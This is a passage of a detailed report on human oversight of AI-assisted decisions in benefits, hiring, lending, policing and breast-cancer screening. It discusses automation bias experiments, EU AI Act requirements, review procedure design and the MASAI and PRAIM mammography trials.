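*Queue & AI* (2026) models how reviewers respond to a backlog. As the queue grows, each minute of their attention becomes more valuable, so they let through cases they would previously have checked. Both of these works offer formal arguments, not measurements of real offices. The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory might suggest. In about 7% of cases in the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice led participants into errors they would probably not have made unaided, and time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. But the experiment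 may have had too few such errors to reveal a difference, and it tested short-term pressure, not months of overwork.

Reviewers may also correct the software for some groups of people and not for others, which average values of d and f do not show.

### Hiring, lending and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant would do. A "generic" model included gender and nationality as inputs, and favoured men and Germans.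 A "fair" model left both out and was somewhat less accurate.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some decided alone, some had advice from the fair model and some had advice from the generic one. The researchers told those with advice which kind of model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead to discrimination. They also paid the professionals according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

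The warning made no detectable difference, since the professionals gave the generic model's advice as much weight as the fair model's. Without advice, their choices had favoured women. The fair model's advice removed this gender gap, while the generic model's advice led them to discriminate against women. The generic model's advice also shifted their choices against Italians, and the fair model's advice did not reduce bias by nationality.

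Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind obedience cannot explain these results. Most would have earned significantly more by following the advice every time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's in-house policy design team, wrote in a summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Both statements are accurate, and advice that people mostly disregard can still shift thousands of decisions in one direction.

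The German and Italian professionals also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that people overrode the fair model partly to suit such preferences. These preferences affected choices about as much with either model as with none. An organisation that removes bias from its model should therefore expect some of it to return through overrides.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

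The experiment used a game with small payments, and real applicants provide more information than six characteristics in a table. Few other studies exist that could show how far its results apply elsewhere. Kaya and Bogers (2026), writing about recruitment, note that there are still few experiments comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions.

### What explanations and training improve

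Explanations make people accept the software's advice more often. In the used-car experiment, participants who read a reason for the advice accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, while those who did not accepted 69.9%. Those who read a reason rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice and the others rejected 40.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the formula, explanations lowered f without raising d. Accuracy rose because the model was right more often than wrong.

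Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details. These participants accepted more correct advice but rejected less of the wrong advice, 35.8% compared with 41.9%. They took agreement between the two verdicts as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether it was. Disagreement did not change their decisions. Even with all the extra information, participants were only 66.9% accurate, well below the model alone.

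This helps to reconcile the two meta-analyses. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. If explanations mostly encourage people to accept the AI's advice, accuracy will rise when the AI is better than they are. A study that measures only overall accuracy will then show a benefit from explanations, even if they don't help people spot errors. An organisation that wants explanations to expose errors should measure how often reviewers reject wrong advice with and without them. Reviewers probably benefit more from something they can verify, such as the payslip behind an income figure, than from a fluent argument for the score.

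There is less evidence about training. Green concludes from earlier research that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but cannot eliminate it. Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task, then offered advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias and better calibrated trust than 702 similar members of the public from nine countries. West Point teaches its students about AI and high-stakes decisions, but it also selects them, and the cadets were volunteers. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

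Changing the procedure may help where instruction does not. Green cites experiments in which results improved when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Another option is to withhold the software's output when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians, but the clinicians missed more true cases.

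### Objections to this evidence

Many experiments test people who have no expertise and little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine gave tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend to paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Studies that gave experts tasks from their own work found much weaker bias or none.

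This is a good reason not to apply a figure from an online experiment to a hospital, but not enough reason to assume that experts are immune. The London police officers and American judges were doing their own jobs, and the hiring and lending professionals had relevant experience, though not with the specific prediction tasks they were given. The 2026 meta-analysis found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants, but the 2024 one found no significant difference.

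The artificial setting may also make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Real reviewers know more and have more at stake, but they also have caseloads and managers. Volunteers judging car prices don't have to worry about overriding a system, but the EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to do so because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.

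Another objection is that review serves purposes besides accuracy. A person can listen to a claimant, consider circumstances that the software does not record and take responsibility for the answer. Green agrees that some decisions need this kind of discretion, but he doubts that people still exercise it fully when they see a score. In simulated cases, judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they were shown a risk assessment.

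Errors also differ in the harm they do. Reviewers in the 5% example correct 200 errors and add 285, but they still reduce total harm if the average error they correct is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the average error they add. That could easily be true if most of their corrections restore wrongly stopped benefits and most of the errors they add are small overpayments. An agency that defends its review this way should say which errors it considers worse and count each kind separately.

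Some expert and field settings do show gains. Participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* performed better overall with AI than without it, although the comparison doesn't show whether the AI would have done better alone. A study of child-protection screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides more direct evidence for human review, because it found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors during their normal work.

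## Designing the human review of a case

A reviewer can correct software only if they have time, evidence of their own and the power to change the result. To build these into its procedure, an organisation can divide the work between software and staff, decide when the reviewer sees the score, have the reviewer rate separate factors, require independent evidence, record reasons and decide where to send doubtful cases. Experiments have tested the timing of the score and the rating of separate factors fairly directly. The case for the other four steps rests more on argument and on the record of reviews that failed.

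Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets the legal minimum for human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some safeguards into the software and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to use reviewers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 14* and *Article 26*).

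Article 14 lists what reviewers must be able to do but prescribes no procedure, and the European Commission has not yet issued its planned guidelines on compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, discusses tests ranging from simple checklists to full experiments. Finding out whether reviewers press an override button at the right moments requires an experiment, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

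### Step 1: Divide the work

The organisation first lists every possible outcome of a case and decides which ones the software may reach alone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a preprint about software for allocating humanitarian aid, proposes a one-way rule: the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. In benefits or lending, this means software may approve a case or queue it, but only a person may refuse it.

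Software may flag a claim for housing support because another claimant has given the same address. Under the one-way rule, the flag only puts the claim in a queue. If the software wrongly approves a claim, the agency loses money that it may get back, but a wrong refusal can make the claimant lose their home.

The one-way rule has a gap when money or staff run short. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to rank households and find the poorest 29%. In a rural evaluation that Nowak cites, the ranking missed 53% of eligible households. Choosing by area, the government's alternative, would have missed more, between 55% and 67%. But a household that the programme misses goes without aid, just as if someone had refused it. Delay can do similar harm, as with the flagged benefit advances in Britain. A one-way rule therefore needs a time limit, after which the agency pays if nobody has reviewed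 the claim. The limit also gives managers a financial reason to assign enough reviewers.

In some fields, any automatic outcome can do harm. Software might clear a scan and leave a cancer untreated, or close a report about a child who is still in danger. The organisation then has to decide which outcomes staff could still correct later, and reserve the rest for people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found many diagnostic arrangements in which the AI scans, highlights or prioritises and clinicians make the final decision.

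The software also needs a way to pass on cases that it handles badly. The EDPS gives the example of a claimant whose income records conflict with their declared income, and warns that a system might not pass such a case to a person unless somebody has designed it to. Staff should also read a random sample of automatic approvals, because the review queue contains none of the cases that the software wrongly approved.

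### Step 2: Decide when the reviewer sees the score

An organisation can show the reviewer the score at the start, reveal it after they have made a first judgement, or hide it altogether, as the DWP does with benefit advances. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order in public agencies, where the system gives its assessment and the official then confirms or changes it. It cites figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi, a Catalan tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The score may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

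In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain judged three defendants from witness statements. The supposed AI system agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants saw its assessment before giving their own judgement, and the rest judged first. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on food choices, in which people who judged first were less likely to follow wrong advice but still sometimes did.

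A trial with doctors suggests the opposite. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors written cases based on real patients and a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional sources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering and 85% when they used it from the start. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who started with the AI did 8.9% better than those who consulted it afterwards, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

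The two results are consistent, given the difference in the quality of the advice. The AI alone scored 87% in the doctors' trial, so doctors usually gained by following it, whereas the Spanish experiment measured what happens when the advice is wrong. In both situations, judging a case before seeing the advice probably makes people rely on the software less, so they catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct outputs.

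*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers some support for this, though it had only 27 participants. Those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, even after the analysis controlled for which answer was right. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), veterinary radiologists who had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice found it less useful.

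Judging the case before seeing the AI's output is therefore better where a wrong output would do serious harm and reviewers have good evidence of their own, as with stopping a benefit. Showing the output first is easier to defend where the software has clearly outperformed staff in tests. Judging first need not take much longer. Doctors who answered before consulting the AI took an average of 57 seconds more per case, a difference that could be due to chance. If the output must come first, the office can prompt reviewers to think before they accept it. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites research in which guided reflection alongside explanations reduced over-reliance and improved predictions of diabetes.

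The software should not be given the reviewer's answer either. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answers still influenced it.

For this step, Article 14 requires only that the system enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. A provider might try to meet this requirement with an on-screen warning, but a warning had no detectable effect in the Commission's own hiring and lending experiment.

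### Step 3: Rate factors separately

People who read a file from start to finish tend to form an impression early and interpret the rest to fit it. The psychiatrists' structured professional judgement counters this by having assessors rate the individual items before they form an overall view. In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a related method for business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol. Decision-makers choose the factors in advance and rate each one on its own facts, ignoring the other ratings. They reach an overall verdict only after rating every factor.

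Kahneman traced the idea to his service in the Israeli army in the 1950s, when interviewers judged recruits by a general impression that predicted very little. He had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving to the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them close their eyes at the end and give an intuitive overall rating. By his account, the six scores together predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the intuitive rating did just as well as the scores when it came after this orderly gathering of facts.

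Most of the evidence for rating factors separately comes from choosing recruits and employees, so a benefits office would be applying the method to a different task. It still suits the housing claim well. The reviewer would rate identity, residence at the address, rent and household membership in turn, marking each as supported, contradicted or not established. Having a "not established" rating keeps a missing document from being treated as suspicious and shows the reviewer what to request. The flag should not be one of the factors, because it would then count twice.

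The two methods suit different decisions. Structured professional judgement requires a written explanation, which is worth the effort when someone has to predict violence or danger to a child. A reviewer deciding whether a claimant qualifies for housing support mostly needs sound findings on each factor, because the benefit's rules then determine the outcome.

### Step 4: Require evidence that does not come from the score

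A reviewer can test a proposed refusal by removing the score from the file. If the remaining evidence would not justify the refusal, the software is making the decision. An explanation of the score does not count as evidence, because it describes how the software reached its output and adds no new information about the person.

A reviewer adds little by rereading the record that the software used, because any mistake in it will mislead both the software and the reviewer. HMRC's travel data could not show that a parent was still working in Britain, but the payroll check that HMRC dropped could have. In the housing claim, the reviewer might ask for the tenancy agreement and phone the landlord, who explains that the building contains two flats, so both claimants live there and neither has lied.

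In credit, the reviewer can verify the facts behind the prediction, such as the applicant's income or a debt that the credit file lists as unpaid, but cannot check the prediction itself. If those facts are right, the reviewer has much less to add.

Article 26 makes this step a legal requirement when police use software to identify people remotely from recorded material. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the software's output. Under Article 14, reviewers must also be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly. At a minimum, they need to know what share of its flags are correct. RisCanvi does not show officials this figure, which is 18%, when they use it, so they probably don't know that most prisoners it rates high-risk will not reoffend.

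### Step 5: Record reasons for agreement and override

If a form requires a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the software, agreeing is quicker. People correct fewer wrong suggestions when a correction takes extra effort, so the form should require the same amount of writing for either choice.

The most useful record contains the reviewer's first judgement, the software's output, the final decision and the evidence for it. Once the office learns the correct answer, it can classify each case where the first judgement and the output differed, according to which was right and which the final decision followed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible combinations.

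| First judgement | Software's output | What the reviewer did | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept their judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switched to the output | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the output | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Kept their judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

When the reviewer and the software agreed from the start, an office cannot tell whether the reviewer relied on the software. An office that shows the score first cannot fill in the table at all, because it never learns what the reviewer would have decided alone. This is another reason to ask reviewers for a judgement before showing them the score, even if only in a sample of cases.

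Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must normally keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs don't have to include a reviewer's reasons, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires reviewers to explain why they agreed with the system. A claimant may appeal after the six months have passed, so an agency should record the reviewer's reasons and keep them until the deadline for a challenge has passed.

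Busy staff will paste stock phrases into any box where they must give reasons. A form that requires them to name the document supporting each rating makes this harder, and a supervisor can check the answer by opening the document.

### Step 6: Give doubt somewhere to go

Reviewers also need the option to answer "unsure". If the form offers only approval and refusal, reviewers in doubt will tend to choose the answer their managers prefer or the software suggested. An unsure reviewer should be able to pass the case to a colleague while any existing payment continues.

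The EDPS describes two ways to organise a second opinion. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, the two people decide without knowing each other's answer, which keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. The double reading of mammograms also relies on a second reader.

When a remote biometric identification system matches, for example, a face on CCTV with a database, Article 14 of the EU AI Act bars the deployer from acting on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not bind the authorities most likely to use such systems.

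The two-person requirement is also fairly easy to satisfy. According to the Act's preamble, reprinted by DATUREX, a German firm that supplies data protection officers, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

Suppose two examiners review each match, and each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9% of false matches (0.3 × 0.3). If the second examiner always follows the first, the figure stays at 30%. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between, even when they work separately, because a close lookalike can fool both. Requiring both to confirm also means losing more true matches. If each examiner wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, and their errors are independent, 19% will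 be lost. That seems a reasonable trade-off before an arrest.

The second person should preferably have more experience than the first. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers. False AI findings cut the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

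Reviewers also need protection from their own managers. The rules allowed advisers in Poland's employment service to change how the software classified job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. A second opinion from outside the reviewer's team makes this pressure harder to apply.

Some of a reviewer's doubts concern the system more than the case. A reviewer who finds two flats flagged as one address for the third time in a week has probably found a fault in the data. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Reviewers need a named person who can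 decide to suspend the system, since few junior employees will switch off a national benefits system on their own.

### How freely reviewers should override

Steps 4 to 6 don't specify how often a reviewer should depart from the software. The argument for doing so rarely goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as recovery from mental illness and reoffending after release from prison. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians did substantially better in at most 16% of the studies.

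Meehl also gave the best-known exception, in which a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The second flat in the housing claim is like the broken leg, because it is easy to verify, it was missing from the software's data, and it removes the reason for the flag.

Meehl's side accepts such exceptions but doubts that people can be trusted to recognise them. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. On this view, an organisation should allow an override only for a specific, verifiable fact and should look into any reviewer who overrides often. Some organisations allow no overrides, as with an Australian tool for assessing care needs.

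The broken-leg example also supports the case against banning overrides or limiting them to a fixed quota. No formula can include every relevant fact, so a ban guarantees a wrong result whenever a missing fact is decisive. A quota can run out just when claimants most need corrections. If a data feed breaks and the software starts flagging every divided house, reviewers may have to make more justified overrides than the quota allows. For high-risk systems, a ban or quota is also hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that reviewers be able to override the output "in any particular situation".

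The earlier break-even arithmetic can settle part of this dispute, because it also applies to a single fact. If the odds are 19 to 1 that the software is right, and both kinds of error do equal harm, a reviewer should reverse its output because of a new fact only if that fact is more than 19 times as common in cases where the software is wrong as in cases where it is right. A broken leg meets that threshold, but a bad impression from an interview almost never does.

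In the earlier example of benefit claims, only 14% of the fraud flags were right, so the odds were about 6 to 1 that a flagged claimant had done nothing wrong. To uphold a flag, the reviewer needs further evidence that is more than six times as common among wrong claims as among correct ones. Following the statistics therefore means clearing the claim unless there is such evidence. Meehl's work does not support officials who uphold flags by default, although they may believe they are deferring to the more accurate method.

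His comparisons also concern predictions, but much of a reviewer's work is establishing facts, for example by phoning a landlord, which a formula can't do. The sensible way to limit overrides is therefore to require the same standard of evidence whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output, without capping the number of overrides. A manager can still investigate an override rate that is unusually high or close to zero.

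### How many reviewers the procedure needs

Suppose an office receives 400 flags a day and a proper review takes 12 minutes. That makes 80 hours of work a day. A reviewer has perhaps six usable hours after meetings, breaks and training, so the office needs 14 reviewers present each day.

With four reviewers, the office has 24 hours of review time a day, or 3.6 minutes a case. Nobody can read a claim, rate four factors and telephone a landlord in that time. If the reviewers take 12 minutes a case, they finish 120 cases a day and leave 280, so 1,400 people are waiting by the end of a five-day week.

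Small additions to the procedure have a visible price:

| Procedure | Hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes a case | 80 | 14 |
| The same, with a second opinion on 10% of cases | 88 | 15 |
| 14 minutes a case, to allow for fuller reasons | 93 | 16 |
| Two full reviews of every case | 160 | 27 |

These figures exclude holidays and sick leave. An office that can afford only four reviewers can instead raise the threshold until the software produces about 120 flags a day. It will miss more wrong claims, but it can examine every flag properly and state openly what it has chosen not to check. If it keeps all 400 flags, reviewers will have only 3.6 minutes for each, and the mostly nominal review will hide the shortage of staff.

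### When AI writes the case summary

The six steps assume that the software returns a score and a person reads the file. General-purpose AI, which uses large language models and can attempt almost any written task, can also summarise the file for that person. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review stops making sense once AI does this.

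Relins and Birks argue that a reviewer who receives a risk score adds context the software lacks and does not have to redo its calculation, whereas an AI summary replaces the reviewer's own analysis. To notice an error in the summary, the reviewer must already know what a correct one would contain or work that out from the file. The AI saves the reviewer this work only if the summary goes unchecked, so Relins and Birks call it "incoherent" to promise both the full time savings and real oversight.

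They add that fluent prose is persuasive whether or not it is accurate, and that the reasons a language model gives for a conclusion may not be what produced it. Limiting such tools to low-stakes paperwork does not solve the problem, since a supervisor may later rely on a routine incident summary when deciding whether a child is at risk. They recommend that police forces choose narrow tools where these can do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to test it on specific policing tasks.

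An AI-written summary undermines several of the six steps. A reviewer who knows the case only through the AI's text cannot judge it before seeing the AI's output. The factor ratings will rest on the facts the AI selected, and none of the evidence will be independent of the AI.

The claim that checking cancels the whole saving is too strong, however. Suppose a file takes 50 minutes to read and 25 minutes to summarise. An officer who reads all of it and then spends 10 minutes correcting an AI draft needs 60 minutes instead of 75, which saves 20% of the time. An officer who spends 10 minutes reading only the draft saves 87%. The paper does seem right that a force that has planned for the larger saving has left no time for checking.

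Linking every sentence of an AI summary to its source page helps a reader find false statements, and supporters of these summaries can also argue that it makes checking quicker than writing. But if the summary leaves out a witness statement, there is no link to follow, and the reader can find the omission only by reading the file.

A better reply is that human summaries also leave things out, and busy supervisors seldom reread the file behind them, so the fair comparison is between the error rates of officers and the AI. Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can measure quality in open-ended text, because there is no agreed standard of correctness. They are right about quality as a whole, but an agency can measure important parts of it. It could take 200 old files that each contain a decisive fact, such as an earlier threat or an alibi, and count how often officers and the AI include that fact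 in their summaries.

The trial with American doctors suggests that AI works well as a second opinion on a case people can read for themselves. The doctors scored higher with a general-purpose model than with conventional sources, but they had the full description of each case in front of them, and it was short enough to finish in about 11 minutes.

An agency could apply the one-way rule here too. Staff might use AI summaries to sort the queue or approve a claim, but would read the underlying documents before refusing anyone. In the office with 400 flags a day, a summary might save time on the write-up, but staff would still need time to read the file within the 12 minutes.

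## Diagnosing patients with AI assistance

The strongest evidence on AI-assisted diagnosis comes from breast screening, because researchers have followed more than half a million women through programmes trying it out. Radiologists find cancer in about six of every 1,000 women whose mammograms (breast X-rays) they examine. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram so that one may catch what the other misses. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to keep this up because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

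### From mammogram to recall

In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's four images independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that of every 1,000 women screened, about 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. Even with two readers and a consensus conference, most recalls are therefore false alarms.

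Programmes have added AI to this process in different ways. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 before anyone read it. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

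In the German study, PRAIM, two radiologists still read each woman's mammograms. The software tagged the mammograms it rated least suspicious as "normal". If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated among the most suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist therefore judged these cases before seeing the AI's assessment.

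ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that a high enough AI score sent a mammogram to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had passed it. This arrangement avoids automation bias until the conference.

### What the MASAI trial found

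The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard double reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in January in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sánchez (2026) discusses them alongside the trial's earlier reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

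| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

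Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. They matter because a programme could find more tumours without preventing any of the dangerous ones. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it produced no more than 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result only just met that condition. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the fall in interval cancers could be due to chance.

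The rise in sensitivity, the third row of the table, also needs care. Researchers calculate it as:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%, where 6.4 is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women and 1.55 the number that appeared between screenings. Finding a tumour that would never have harmed the woman raises this figure just as much as finding a deadly one. With roughly 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported reading found about 74 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some may be overdiagnosis, meaning tumours that would never have caused trouble.

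*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the more hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity also increased for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts, which are more likely to be overdiagnosed. But we would also expect to see small, early tumours if some of them were harmless. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it can't settle the question.

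The women were assigned to groups at random, so differences between the groups beyond random variation come from the reading procedure. But the trial tested the procedure as a whole, so it can't show how often a radiologist corrected a wrong score, or how the software would have done alone. It also covered only one national programme and one product.

Changing the software can also change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have had only one reader: about 13% with the older version and 6.5% with the newer. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so the upgrade did not help with those.

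### What PRAIM adds

PRAIM followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of the women. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

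In the study, the safety net flagged 2,233 mammograms that a radiologist had judged clear, and the radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them. Of the 541 recalls that followed, 204 (more than one in three) led to a cancer diagnosis.

When radiologists questioned mammograms that the software had tagged as normal, they seldom found cancer. The software tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal, and radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference. The programme recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls.

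Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. The programme would have found 16.7% more cancers than standard reading instead of 17.6% more, and recalled 15% fewer women, with well under half the reading work. On accuracy alone, these results strongly support letting the software clear these mammograms by itself. But 20 women were diagnosed earlier because a radiologist disagreed with the tag. The radiologists, who typically spent 16 seconds on each tagged mammogram, were also most likely to notice if a software update started tagging cancers as normal. A programme that stopped these readings would still need someone to read a random sample.

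Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 safety-net alerts. The researchers planned to check after two to three years, by which time any cancers the radiologists missed should have become apparent.

PRAIM's weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer for mammograms the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the difficult ones. The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to cases that a given pair of radiologists was about equally likely to read with or without the AI. Before the correction, the AI group had more recalls than the control group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4, but after it, the AI group had slightly fewer. The researchers ran many checks on the method, including a comparison with no real AI effect, which correctly showed almost no effect. Even so, PRAIM's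 results depend on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's do not, and the researchers include staff of Vara, which makes the software.

PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. There was one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

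### When the AI is wrong

Both studies measured the net effect of AI that is usually right. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested what happens when the AI is wrong. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale after seeing suggested grades that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

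| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the cases wrong where the AI's suggestion was misleading. Inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated the danger, which in practice would lead to needless tests.

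These figures are weak evidence of how often it happens in a clinic. Almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than software in real use gets wrong, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how they would have done without one.

A missing alert can do as much harm as a false one. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This was because readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them, according to eye-tracking results reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

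AI can have this effect and still improve screening overall. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment. Readers would then miss about three more cancers. If the AI's marks help them find four more of the other 90, the programme still detects more cancers overall. MASAI's increase of nearly seven percentage points in sensitivity already accounts for any such losses. But this average does not show that a woman whose cancer the AI missed is worse off than she would have been with two unaided readers.

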